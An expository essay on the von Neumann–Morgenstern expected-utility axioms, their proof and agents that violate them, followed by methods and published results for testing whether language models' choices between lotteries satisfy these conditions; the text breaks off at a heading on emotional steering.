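1. She prefers the gamble at every chance above 80%. By mixture continuity, she must rank it at least as high as her job at exactly 80%.
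2. If she strictly preferred it at 80%, she would still prefer it at slightly below 80%, where she is supposed to have no ranking. So at 80% she must be indifferent.
3. By the same reasoning, she must be indifferent at 50%.
4. By transitivity, she is then indifferent between an 80% and a 50% chance of her dream, which is absurd.

The general theorem assumes only a weak form of transitivity and at least one strict preference, not independence. A theory that allows gaps therefore has to drop one of the two conditions. Galaabaatar and colleagues call Lena's preference *fragile* if she definitely prefers the gamble at exactly 80% but has no ranking just below it. They call it *flimsy* if she has no ranking at 80% but prefers the gamble at every higher chance.

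Galaabaatar and colleagues regard both properties as undesirable. Neither looks like a serious fault in Lena's case, since she has no precise idea where her uncertainty begins. She also meets Jeffrey's weaker requirement, that an agent *could* fill the gaps without breaking the other conditions. She could settle on any matching probability between 50% and 80%, and the standard gamble would then give her job a utility. Until she does, the gamble can only place that utility within a range.

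## How the conditions together yield a utility function

The standard gamble gives an outcome a number by matching it with a chance of something better. The other conditions let us rank every lottery from a few of these numbers. Suppose an agent ranks four outcomes A, B, C and D, from best to worst. Let "the p% gamble" mean a single draw that gives A with probability p% and otherwise D. The agent is indifferent between B and the 70% gamble, and between C and the 40% gamble. Under the other conditions, these two indifferences are enough to infer that the agent prefers the 60% gamble to an even chance of B or C.

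### The proof

In the proof, independence applies to staged lotteries, where one lottery can be a prize in another, and reduction is a separate condition.

1. *Completeness and transitivity* put the outcomes in order. Since there are finitely many, there is a best one and a worst one. Set u(A) = 1 and u(D) = 0.
2. *Independence and reduction* together imply dominance, so a higher chance of A is always better.
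3. *Solvability* gives every other outcome a matching gamble, and by step 2 there is only one. Use its chance of A as the outcome's utility, so u(B) = 0.7 and u(C) = 0.4.
4. *Independence* lets us replace B with the 70% gamble and C with the 40% gamble. If the agent preferred the lottery before or after a replacement, it would also have to prefer one of the two prizes, and it doesn't. *Completeness* therefore makes it indifferent to each replacement, and *transitivity* to both together.
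5. *Reduction* collapses the two stages. The chance of A is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55, so the agent is indifferent between the original lottery and the 55% gamble.
6. By step 2, the agent prefers the 60% gamble to the 55% gamble. By *transitivity*, it also prefers the 60% gamble to the even chance of B or C.

The same steps work for any lottery L with outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. It collapses to a gamble whose chance of A is

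p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

which is L's expected utility. On this scale, then, expected utility is itself a probability, namely the chance of the best outcome in the gamble that the agent ranks level with L. Since the agent prefers higher chances of A, it ranks lotteries by expected utility. (If the agent ranks A and D equally, it is indifferent between all lotteries, and any constant function will do.)

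Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all the conditions. Reduction holds because expected utility depends only on final probabilities. Independence holds because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by a positive number.

Textbooks arrange the proof in different ways. Wright (2014), in *Utility Theory*, lists step 2 as a separate axiom, *monotonicity*. He needs it because his version of independence only covers replacing a prize with an equally good one. Without it, an agent could satisfy all his other axioms and still rank every chance of $100, however small, as equal to $100 for certain. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* derives monotonicity from full independence and directly finds a matching gamble for every lottery, not just for every outcome. This requires A and D to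 be the best and worst of all *lotteries* too, which Peterson, in *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*, also derives from independence.

The numbers must be the matching probabilities, or a rescaling of them with a different zero and unit. Taking their square roots, for example, would keep the four outcomes in order and leave A at 1 and D at 0, but it would raise B to about 0.84 and C to about 0.63. The even chance of B or C would then average about 0.73 and wrongly rank above the 60% gamble.

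### An agent without solvability

Suppose D is a catastrophe, and the agent ranks lotteries lexicographically, first by their risk of D and then by everything else. Shakerinava and colleagues call the axiom behind this ranking "Safety First". Like the woman who would not risk death for a dollar, the agent violates only solvability. The proof fails at step 3 because no gamble matches C.

The safety-first agent prefers A to C but chooses a certain C over both the 99% and the 99.9999% gamble. An expected-utility agent could do the same if u(C) were 0.9999999, but it would then accept the 99.999999% gamble, which the safety-first agent also refuses. Any expected-utility agent that prefers A to C gives C a utility below 1, so it must accept some gamble that carries a risk of D.

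No finite list of choices can distinguish the safety-first agent from every expected-utility agent, because one with a large enough aversion to D would make all the same choices on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers propose safety-first rankings as a precise form of the precautionary principle, for risks such as a climate catastrophe.

### An agent without independence

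Suppose a rank-dependent agent squares the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome. It then values the 70% gamble at 0.7² = 0.49 and the 40% gamble at 0.4² = 0.16. If B is worth 0.49 to the agent and C is worth 0.16, its matching gambles are the same as before.

An even chance of B or C guarantees at least C, with a 50% chance of improving on it. The agent values this lottery at

0.16 + 0.5² × (0.49 − 0.16) = 0.2425.

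The 50% gamble is worth 0.5² = 0.25, so the agent chooses it. An expected-utility agent with the same matching gambles would value the lottery over B and C at 0.55 and the 50% gamble at 0.5, so it would choose the lottery. An expected-utility agent that valued B and C less could choose the gamble, so the choice is inconsistent with expected utility only in combination with the two matches.

The rank-dependent agent satisfies the other conditions. It gives every lottery a single value, so its ranking is complete and transitive. That value depends only on the final probabilities, as reduction requires, and varies continuously with them, which yields solvability. The proof fails at step 4 for this agent. Substituting the matching gambles for B and C reduces the lottery to the 55% gamble, which the agent values at 0.3025, but it values the original lottery at 0.2425.

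MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates the effect of independence with a triangle in which each point is a lottery over three outcomes. For outcomes A, B and D, the horizontal position is the probability of B and the vertical position is the probability of A. Independence makes the lines that join equally good lotteries straight, because mixing two equally good lotteries produces another that is just as good. It also makes the lines parallel, because mixing both lotteries with D in the same proportion moves them towards the corner where D is certain without changing the direction of the line between them. If u(B) = 0.7, a gain of 7 percentage points in the probability of A always offsets a loss of 10 points in the probability of B.

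These lines are curved for the rank-dependent agent. In *weighted linear utility theory* they are straight but need not be parallel, so an agent's attitude to risk can vary with how much is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Bottomley and Williamson defended this theory in 2024.

### An agent without reduction

An agent might dislike learning a lottery's outcome in stages. *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (Dillenberger, 2010) describes agents that never prefer a staged lottery to the equivalent single draw. Like Segal's agent, they value staged lotteries one stage at a time and are indifferent to when a single draw takes place, so they satisfy independence for staged lotteries.

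One such agent uses the economist Faruk Gul's 1991 theory of disappointment. Suppose it values a lottery at a weighted average in which outcomes worse than the lottery's own value count double. With A at 1 and D at 0, the 70% gamble is worth

0.7 / (0.7 + 2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.538,

and the 40% gamble is worth 0.4 / (0.4 + 2 × 0.6) = 0.25. Let B and C have these values, so that the matches are again the same.

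Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets to play the 70% gamble or the 40% gamble. The agent replaces the two gambles with B and C and values the arrangement at

(0.5 × 0.538 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 + 2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.346.

The agent values the 52% gamble at 0.52 / (0.52 + 2 × 0.48) ≈ 0.351, so it chooses that gamble. But the staged arrangement gives a 55% chance of A, and both options otherwise give D. The agent has given up a three-percentage-point higher chance of its best outcome to avoid a second stage. No expected-utility agent that prefers A to D would do this, whatever utilities it gave B and C, so this one choice is enough to detect the violation.

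The agent follows the proof through step 4, since it is indifferent when the matching gambles replace B and C, and departs from it only at step 5. But its choices between *single* draws also violate independence. It prefers B for certain to the 68% gamble, yet prefers the 34% gamble to a 50% chance of B with D otherwise. Halving both winning probabilities reverses its preference, as in Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem.

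Dillenberger proves that, for the agents he describes, never preferring a staged lottery is equivalent to a condition on single draws. The condition is that if the agent weakly prefers a lottery to a sure prize, it still weakly prefers the mixture containing that lottery when both are mixed with a third lottery in the same proportions. Expected-utility agents satisfy this condition too, but they are indifferent to staging, because averaging within each stage and then across stages gives the same result as averaging once. So an agent that dislikes staging but doesn't care when a single draw takes place must violate independence for single draws. An agent that values lotteries one stage at a time can satisfy independence and still violate reduction only if it cares when a draw takes place, as Kreps and Porteus's agents do.

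The rank-dependent agent with squared probabilities sometimes prefers a staged lottery to the equivalent single draw, so it would be a poor example here. Suppose it values money at face value and has an even chance of $1 or a ticket with a 70.7% chance of $2. It values the ticket at 2 × 0.707² ≈ $1, so the whole arrangement is also worth about $1 to it, but the equivalent single draw is worth only about $0.85. According to Dillenberger, any rank-dependent agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will sometimes prefer staging.

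Some people seem to dislike staging. Dillenberger cites an experiment by Bellemare and colleagues (2005), whose subjects all had to commit the same amount to a risky investment in each of three periods. Those who expected to hear the result after every draw invested significantly less than those who expected to hear only the final total. In Dillenberger's theory, for many of the preferences he considers, dividing a lottery into enough suitable stages makes it almost as unattractive as getting the worst prize for certain.

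### What the theorem leaves open

The utility function only describes an agent's choices, so it can't show how the agent makes them. One agent might multiply probabilities by utilities, while another looks up each choice in a table. If they always make the same choices, the proof gives them the same function.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that one could represent a bank machine as a human teller who never tires, though it isn't one. They discuss theorems that derive an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities, but the point also applies to theorems that derive only utilities. In another of their examples, Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his dispositions to choose unchanged. He now wants to endanger Irene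 Adler and knows how, but he still acts to keep her safe. The theorem therefore assigns him the same utilities as before, even though they no longer describe what he wants.

Someone might object that this is impossible because wanting something just *is* being disposed to choose it. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this is a further claim about minds, which the theorem doesn't establish. They also doubt that it's true, since people often act against what they know to be in their own interest.

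The utilities also do not measure how much the agent would enjoy each outcome. Two people might enjoy B equally, compared with A and D, but the more cautious one would want a higher chance of A before giving up a certain B, so their utilities for B would differ. Quiggin recounts that Savage warned against confusing these utilities with an older idea of utility that had nothing to do with risk, and that the economist Kenneth Arrow called numerical utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". Economists have not always heeded the warning. Quiggin quotes Wakker's observation that game theorists use the same function as a unit of exchange between players, which Wakker finds as questionable as using it to measure welfare.

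The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. Savage's theorem of 1954 derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, as Ramsey had sketched in 1926, but it needs further conditions.

The conditions don't distinguish good aims from bad ones. Suppose A is a patient's full recovery, D is the patient's death, and B and C are partial recoveries. A doctor might give A, B, C and D utilities of 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. A poisoner could have the opposite preferences, with utilities of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Both satisfy every condition. The poisoner chooses the even chance of B or C over the 60% gamble because its expected utility to him is 0.45, compared with 0.4 for the gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected-utility theory cannot describe an agent's *reasons* for its preferences. A second doctor who cared only about her success rate could therefore have the same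 utilities as the first.

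## Turning the conditions into tests for a language model

To test whether a language model's choices satisfy the conditions, a researcher offers it pairs of options and records which option it picks from each pair. A single answer rarely shows a violation, because each condition links several choices. The researcher therefore needs a group of prompts for each condition and a rule for scoring the answers together.

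### Reduction: two lotteries against the same sure amounts

Suppose a lottery gives a 50% chance of a ticket and otherwise pays $10, and the ticket pays $50 with probability 60% and otherwise $10. The equivalent single draw gives a 30% chance of $50 and a 70% chance of $10. Asking the model to choose between the two is a poor test, because an indifferent agent may pick either one, or always pick the one that comes first.

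Comparing each lottery with the same sure amounts is more informative. The researcher asks the model to choose between the single draw and each whole-dollar amount from $12 to $30, then does the same with the staged lottery. Suppose the model chooses the single draw over every amount up to $21, but the staged lottery only over amounts up to $18. It values the staged lottery at about $3 less, which violates reduction, even though its answers for the two lotteries agree at 16 of the 19 amounts.

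Another method needs only two prompts. The researcher adds $1 to every prize in the staged lottery and offers it against the unchanged single draw, then moves the extra dollar to the single draw and asks again. An agent that satisfies reduction and prefers more money to less chooses the lottery with the extra dollar both times. The model above would turn down the staged lottery even with the extra dollar, but a model that valued the staged lottery only 50 cents less than the single draw would pass despite violating reduction.

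The researcher can also ask the model separately for the overall chance of winning $50. If the model answers 30% and still values the staged lottery at less, faulty multiplication is probably not the reason.

### Independence: a pair with and without a common component

Suppose the first choice is between $40 for certain and an 80% chance of $60. The second choice mixes each option with a 75% chance of nothing, so it is between a 25% chance of $40 and a 20% chance of $60.

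| First choice | Second choice | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $40 for certain | 25% chance of $40 | Consistent |
| 80% chance of $60 | 20% chance of $60 | Consistent |
| $40 for certain | 20% chance of $60 | Common-ratio reversal |
| 80% chance of $60 | 25% chance of $40 | Opposite reversal |

The simplest score is the share of pairs without a reversal. But the researcher should count the two kinds of reversal separately, because random mistakes and a real preference for certainty produce them in different proportions.

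The test needs more than one common component, because a rank-dependent agent that squares probabilities never reverses its preference in a common-ratio pair, where the common component is $0. With utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $40 and 1.6 for $60, the agent prefers an 80% chance of $60 (worth 0.64 × 1.6 = 1.024) to a sure $40. If the common component is instead a 75% chance of $40, the agent chooses between a sure $40 and a lottery with a 20% chance of $60, a 75% chance of $40 and a 5% chance of nothing. The lottery is worth 0.95² + 0.2² × 0.6 ≈ 0.93, so the agent now takes the sure $40. This reversal violates independence.

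The options also need to involve a trade-off. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Their sample prompt for independence offers a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Anyone who prefers more money to less takes the first option, just as they would take $30 over $20. The rank-dependent agent therefore passes this item, as does almost any other agent that violates independence.

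### Solvability: a sweep of probabilities

A solvability test is a standard gamble with the probabilities fixed in advance. The researcher might ask the model to choose between $50 for certain and a gamble that pays either $90 or $10, with the chance of $90 rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The choices at 0% and 100% check whether the model understands the question, because the gamble then pays $10 or $90 for certain.

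Suppose the model takes the $50 up to 50%, the gamble at 60%, the $50 at 70%, and the gamble from 80% on. An expected-utility agent would switch once, but this model switches three times. Changing its answer at either 60% or 70% would leave a single switch, so 10 of its 11 answers fit an expected-utility agent. Tak and colleagues test continuity this way, in steps of 5 percentage points, and lower a model's score for extra switches.

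But a sweep can't refute solvability, because solvability requires only one matching probability, which may always lie between those the researcher has tried. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) makes the general point that continuity conditions have no content for a finite collection of options.

In practice, a sweep tests whether the gamble keeps its advantage once it has become the better option. Two agents show how this differs from solvability. Tom, whose valuation of a gamble jumps by $3 at even odds, switches exactly once between a sure $20 and a gamble on $30 and $10. He gets a perfect score, although no probability makes him indifferent. The second agent values gambles at their expected payoff but dislikes chances near 70%. The amount it deducts rises gradually from nothing at 60% to $20 at 70%, then falls gradually back to nothing at 80%. A gamble on $90 and $10 is therefore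 worth $58 to this agent when the chance of $90 is 60%, $46 at 70% and $74 at 80%. For any sure amount between $46 and $58, the agent is indifferent at three probabilities, so it satisfies solvability for these outcomes, but its answers in a sweep can switch three times.

### Checking all the answers together

A finite set of answers can still refute expected utility, even when no two prompts form a matched pair for any one condition. Suppose u($10) = 0 and u($90) = 1. If a model takes $50 for certain over a 70% chance of $90 (otherwise $10), its u($50) must be at least 0.7. If it also takes a 30% chance of $90 over a 50% chance of $50, again with $10 otherwise, then 0.5 × u($50) is at most 0.3, so u($50) is at most 0.6. No value of u($50) fits both answers. Every choice between lotteries gives such an inequality, and a computer can quickly check whether any utilities satisfy thousands of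 them at once.

Andrews recommends complete tests, meaning that if a model passes, no further analysis of the same answers could show that it departs from the standard. In one of his examples, nobody states the probabilities, and a model has $100 to spend on two kinds of claim, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it stays dry. When rain claims cost 60 cents and dry claims 40 cents, it buys 120 rain claims and 70 dry ones. When the prices are swapped, it buys 70 rain claims and 120 dry ones. For an expected-utility agent that isn't risk seeking, the first purchase makes sense only if the chance of rain is at least 60%, and the second only if it is at most 40%.

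These numbers are invented, but Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published the test in 2015. Andrews adds a score, which is 1 exactly when the purchases fit expected utility with some probabilities and a suitable utility function. Here the score is 70/120, or about 0.58, because the contradiction disappears only if we ignore differences as large as that between 70 and 120 claims. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of nobody who had run such a test on a language model.

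### How often a perfect agent seems to fail

This scoring assumes that each answer expresses a preference. Suppose an agent has perfect expected-utility preferences but picks the wrong option 10% of the time. In an independence pair, its answers reverse whenever it makes exactly one mistake, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. Mistakes affect longer tests more often, and in a sweep of 21 prompts the same agent would produce a single clean switch only about 14% of the time.

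With a constant error rate, half the reversals go in each direction, so a surplus in one direction would point to a real violation. But agents usually make more mistakes when the options are close. In a *random utility model*, the agent adds a random error to the utility of each option and takes the option with the higher total. In the *logit* version, the agent chooses A over B with probability

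1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is A's expected utility minus B's, measured in units of the noise. Let the utilities be 0 for nothing, 18 for $40 and 20 for $60. The sure $40 is worth 18 and the 80% chance of $60 is worth 16, so d = 2 and the agent takes the $40 in 88% of trials. Scaling both gambles by one quarter brings the values down to 4.5 and 4. Now d = 0.5, and the agent takes the chance of $40 in only 62% of trials.

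The agent's underlying preferences satisfy independence, even though its choices look like a common-ratio violation. If its errors in the two choices are independent, it makes the common-ratio reversal in 33% of pairs and the opposite reversal in 7%, so counting reversals in each direction doesn't distinguish error from a real violation either. McGranaghan and colleagues designed their study of 900 people around this problem.

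Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that the result depends on where the noise enters. In a *random expected utility* model, the utilities of the prizes vary between occasions, and the agent maximizes expected utility exactly, given its utilities at the time. Dividing both winning probabilities by four then also divides the noise by four, so the agent takes the chance of $40 equally often in both choices. Under this model, a drop from 88% to 62% would be a genuine violation.

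Echenique and Tserenjigmid consider random utilities for the prizes a better random version of expected utility than noise added to each lottery. They object that an agent with noise added to each lottery almost never has expected-utility preferences at any given moment, and may even choose a lottery that is worse in every respect. To find out which kind of noise a model has, a researcher can therefore sometimes offer it a choice between a 25% chance and a 20% chance of $40. A model with random utilities only for the prizes would never take the 20% chance, provided its utility for $40 is always higher than its utility for $0.

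### Designs that allow for noise

The simplest remedy is to repeat each prompt and compare majorities. Echenique and Tserenjigmid's *strong* test requires only that if an agent usually takes the $40 in the first choice, it also usually takes the chance of $40 in the second. Shares of 88% and 62% pass, but the 80% and 35% in Kahneman and Tversky's one-stage problems fail. The test works under both kinds of noise, though it will miss a real violation that moves a share from 95% to 55%.

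When it was applied to 143 earlier experiments on people, 41% showed the common-ratio effect and 7% showed the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data, both figures were 10%. Noise therefore seems unable to explain all the classic results, but the effect depends heavily on the prizes and probabilities an experimenter chooses.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten versions of Meta's Llama models on repeated choices between gambles. The models chose between every pair within five sets of five gambles, with each pair shown in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 trials. The researchers compared two probabilistic versions of transitivity with a statistical model that put no restriction on the choice shares. The first version requires that if a language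 model takes A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it also takes A over C at least half the time. The second allows the ranking to change from trial to trial, provided that each ranking is transitive. The researchers counted a violation only if the answers were more than about three times as probable under the unrestricted model as under the transitive one.

Another design keeps the mixing weight fixed and changes only the common component. In both of Allais's original choices, the options differ only on the same 11 tickets out of 100. The difference in expected utility is therefore the same in both choices, and simple logit noise produces the same choice shares in each. But the noise may be larger for lotteries that are harder to evaluate. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, warn that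 paired choices can mislead in problems of this type too.

Their alternative, used in the study of 900 people, is *matched valuations*. The researcher might ask what sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of $100, and then what prize with a 25% chance is as good as a 20% chance of $100. An agent whose utility is the square root of the money would answer $64 both times, because 0.8 × √100 = 8 and 8² = 64.

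Noise can distort the average of these answers. Suppose the agent misjudges each comparison by one unit of utility, up or down with equal probability. In the first task, it answers (8 + 1)² = $81 or (8 − 1)² = $49, which average $65. In the second, it looks for a prize whose utility, multiplied by 0.25, is 2 + 1 or 2 − 1, so it answers 12² = $144 or 4² = $16, which average $80. The higher average in the second task looks like a common-ratio effect, though the agent has none. The second answer is higher exactly half the time, as it should be without such an effect, but Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that this count can also be misleading when the errors in the two answers are correlated. Asking the questions in separate conversations removes one source of correlation.

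A researcher should also not expect a model's choices to match its valuations exactly. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) treats both as noisy measures of the same preferences and shows that a stable preference can produce a much wider range of results when the noise differs between choosing and valuing.

### Order, labels and wording

A model that always picks the first option gets a perfect independence score if both prompts list the options in the same order, and a score of zero if one prompt reverses the order. Now suppose the bias is moderate, so that being first adds 1 to an option's advantage, and d is 0.5 in favour of the chance of $40. The model then takes the chance of $40 in 82% of trials when it comes first and in 38% when it comes second. The average, 60%, is close to the 62% expected without the bias, but a researcher who used only one order could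 find a majority for the wrong option.

Tak and colleagues ask each of their completeness questions with the options in both orders and count a changed answer as a violation. Labels can also change the answer if a model tends to choose the letter A, so the researcher should vary the letters separately from the positions. In some of Tak and colleagues' other tasks, the model must instead repeat the text of the option it chooses.

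Small changes of wording can also produce very different answers, as Song and colleagues found when they wrote probabilities as fractions or percentages and prizes as "5.00", "5.00 dollars" or "$5.00". Andrews counts disagreements of this kind as violations. That is reasonable when testing expected utility, since no utility function gives the same lottery two different ranks. But it doesn't show which condition failed, and if one prompt in a pair used percentages and the other used fractions, the model's preference could reverse because of the format alone. It is therefore better to keep the wording fixed within a pair and vary it between pairs.

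The form of the answer can also affect the choice. Song and colleagues allowed only a single *token* (a word or piece of a word), because some models had produced unusable text without this limit. The limit makes answers easy to score but prevents a model from working out the probabilities before it answers.

### What "indifferent" means

Allowing "indifferent" as a third answer avoids forcing a choice, but a model may give that answer for reasons that reveal little about how it ranks the options. Tak and colleagues print the reasoning of a small model, Qwen3-4B, that was asked to choose between $20 and $30. The model wrote that an AI cannot receive money and that it should therefore answer "Indifferent", but then it picked the $30. When the prompt also told it to act angry, it answered "Indifferent", reasoning that anger would make it stop caring about the choice.

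A model that answered "indifferent" to everything would satisfy completeness, transitivity, reduction and independence, because its answers fit a utility function that gives every outcome the same number. Solvability would not apply, since the model would never rank three outcomes strictly. Tests therefore need some prompts with an obviously better option. After an "indifferent" answer, the researcher can also add a dollar to one side, as with the staged lottery, and check whether the model then prefers that side.

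### Familiar problems, roles and temperature

Many textbooks include the Allais choices and Kahneman and Tversky's problems, often with a discussion of the "rational" answer. A model that has learned these passages might repeat the common human choices or Savage's correction of them, and neither would show how it handles lotteries in general. Song and colleagues' gambles also came from published experiments. A researcher can test for memorization by comparing the model's choices on the original problems with its choices on versions that have the same structure but new numbers, such as prizes 7% larger and slightly different probabilities. The changes should be small, because large ones could alter the effect even in an agent that had never seen the problem.

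A model that plays a cautious retiree in one prompt and a professional gambler in the next may reverse its choices while staying consistent within each role. Andrews therefore recommends using one role for each batch of questions. He also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which specialist roles, such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert", made a model's purchases substantially less consistent with utility maximization, so results from one role may not carry over to another.

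*Temperature* is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. If the model answers with a single token, halving the temperature doubles d in the logit formula. Shares of 88% and 62% at a temperature of 1 become 98% and 73% at 0.5, and both approach 100% near zero. At zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so one sample of each prompt is enough for the strong test. But repeating the prompt then gives no new information, and a preference of 51% looks the same as one of 99%. These calculations don't hold exactly when the model writes out its reasoning first, because the temperature also changes the reasoning.

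### Instructions to maximize money

Tak and colleagues' sample prompts for continuity and independence include the instruction "Your goal should be to maximize your monetary gain" because these tests need outcomes in a known order. But the instruction also largely determines the answers. A gamble between $30 and $10 has a higher expected payoff than a certain $20 whenever the chance of $30 is above 50%, so a model that calculates averages correctly will switch from the $20 to the gamble only once, as that chance passes 50%.

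Such a prompt tests whether a model can follow a rule and do the arithmetic. It can't show whether the model's own choices satisfy independence, because choosing by expected money already satisfies it. A model could also lose points for coherent preferences. A risk-averse model that switched at 65%, like Maria, would pass the test for a single switch but fail any test that compared its answers with the highest expected payoff.

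Leaving out the instruction only partly solves the problem, because a model may calculate expected money anyway, especially if the researcher asks it to name a value. The model has no obvious formula for outcomes without a price, such as different holidays or different uses of an hour. The researcher first has to find out how the model ranks these outcomes, by asking about every pair in both orders, and can then form probability mixtures of them as usual.

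### A graded measure

Since no noisy agent will satisfy the conditions perfectly, Helzner measures how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility. In his model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(α × EU), where EU is the option's expected utility and α is the agent's *sensitivity*. At α = 0, the agent chooses at random, and as α grows, it chooses the best option more reliably. With two options, this is the logit formula with d equal to α times the difference in expected utility. If α is 10, the agent chooses the better of two options 88% of the time when they differ by 0.2, and 62% of the time when they differ by 0.05.

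Doubling all the utilities would have the same effect as doubling α, so Helzner sets the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. Values of α from tests with different outcomes still can't be compared, because the worst and best outcomes may be further apart in one test than in another.

Helzner tried the method on two older models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one task, the model chose which of several insurance claims to send to investigators. In the other, it chose between bets on urns, some with unknown contents, with prizes of up to $3. The models made about 300 choices at each of five temperatures. He had noticed a bias towards certain positions in preliminary runs, so he presented each problem in three orders.

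GPT-4o became less sensitive to expected utility as the temperature rose. On the urns, its estimated α fell from 110 at a temperature of 0 to 52 at 1.5. Helzner put the probability of a downward trend at 98% for the urns and 99% for the insurance claims. Claude showed no clear trend in either task, but the experiment could have missed an effect. On the insurance claims, it could reliably detect only falls in α of about 36 or more per unit of temperature, and even GPT-4o's fall in that task was about 25.

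These numbers don't show that either language model satisfies independence. The statistical model didn't have the true chances of each outcome, so it inferred the agent's beliefs from the agent's choices and written assessments of the options, which it converted into 32 numbers per option. With only 30 options in each task, it could fit almost any pattern of beliefs. A language model that consistently ranked bets by some other rule, such as their worst possible prize, might also get a high α.

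Lotteries with stated probabilities would make the test stricter because the beliefs would no longer be free to vary. Helzner describes a version of his method that includes these lotteries but has so far tried it only on simulated agents. Replacing 25 of 50 choices with such lotteries did not detectably improve the estimate of α, whereas increasing ordinary choices from 25 to 50 reduced its error by 27%.

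## What direct tests have found in language models

### Early tests

*A Pilot Evaluation of ChatGPT and DALL-E 2 on Decision Making* (2023) reports one of the first attempts to test whether a language model satisfies independence. The prompt stated that the user preferred a watch to an egg, then asked ChatGPT which of two bets to take, one with even chances of a watch or a computer and the other with even chances of an egg or a computer. ChatGPT recommended the bet with the watch, and the paper concluded that ChatGPT's answers were "aligned somewhat with the independence axiom".

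The computer is a common component of the two bets, so the question has the right form. But the prompt supplied the preference, so the answer only shows that ChatGPT could apply the condition to a given ranking. The question also involves no trade-off, so most agents that violate independence would pass it too.

*STEER* (2024), a larger benchmark of economic skills, tests transitivity and independence over lotteries separately. It describes independence as keeping the same preference between two lotteries "regardless of the presence of other alternatives", so introducing a third lottery C should not change a preference for A over B. This wording fits the condition about menus better than the one about mixtures. *STEER* also scores models by accuracy, so a model can do well by knowing what the theory requires.

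### Four conditions in small open models

Tak and colleagues carried out the most direct study so far. Most of the models in their detailed results are small and open, which means anyone can download and run them. They used Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, Olmo3 with 7 billion, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. Some of these are *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can switch this reasoning on or off in Qwen3, while Olmo3 has separate versions with and without it.

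The last column of the table shows how often a model would pass if it chose at random between the two options each time.

| Condition | What the model must do to pass | Random pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Choose the same option when the order is reversed | 50% |
| Transitivity | Avoid a cycle in its choices among three options | 75% |
| Solvability ("continuity") | Switch only once between a sure $20 and a gamble on $30 and $10, at 21 probabilities | About 1 in 100,000 |
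| Independence | Keep the same ranking when both options gain a common component | 50% |

Across model families, models complied with the conditions more often when they could think first. Tak and colleagues chart the compliance rates but do not give percentages in the text or say how many questions each rate covers. They conclude that models without thinking often fail even basic requirements of rationality. Their main analysis of preferences uses only Qwen3-4B with thinking switched on.

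The order of the options could explain much of this gap. A model that always picks the first option would fail every completeness question. The sample questions for transitivity compare a lie that saves a life, a silence that leads to a death and a truth that leads to a death. The same model would pass these, because the first options in the three prompts happen to form a consistent ranking. One of these models, the version of Olmo3 without thinking, largely followed the order of the options in another task.

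The completeness score is also a poor measure of gaps in a model's ranking. The prompts allow only "A", "B" or "Indifferent", so a model that can't compare two options can say so only by disobeying the prompt. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to choose between $105 tomorrow and $100 today. It went back and forth about interest rates, wrote several times that it wasn't sure, and answered "Indifferent". The test doesn't check whether an extra dollar would change this answer.

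Each answer also shows which option the model prefers but not how strongly, because Tak and colleagues always took the model's most probable output. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes how to measure strength using the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers. If a model is indifferent between two options and has no bias towards either label, each label should get a probability of one half.

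### Choices without an instruction to maximize money

The models were instructed to maximize money, so their scores for solvability and independence mostly measure how well they do arithmetic. Tak and colleagues provide better evidence about independence in a separate task without that instruction.

In this task, the model chose between a sure $10, $20, $50 or $100 and a gamble with a stated chance of a larger prize. The chance of winning ranged from 30% to 70%, and the gamble's expected payoff was between 15% below and 15% above the sure amount. For example, the model might choose between $100 for certain and a 40% chance of $275, which has an expected payoff of $110. An agent that valued money at face value but squared probabilities would value this gamble at 0.16 × $275 = $44, so it would take the $100.

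When choosing between a gamble and a sure amount with thinking switched on, Qwen3-4B mostly took the option with the higher expected payoff, and its choice switched sharply where the two were equal. Tak and colleagues also estimated how much weight it gave to each probability and found almost no distortion. An agent that behaves like this at every probability satisfies independence. Models without thinking often chose the gamble at about the same rate whether its expected payoff was above or below the sure amount.

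This is fairly good evidence that Qwen3-4B satisfies independence for simple money gambles with mid-range probabilities. It doesn't cover the very high and very low probabilities in the Allais choices.

### Emotional steering

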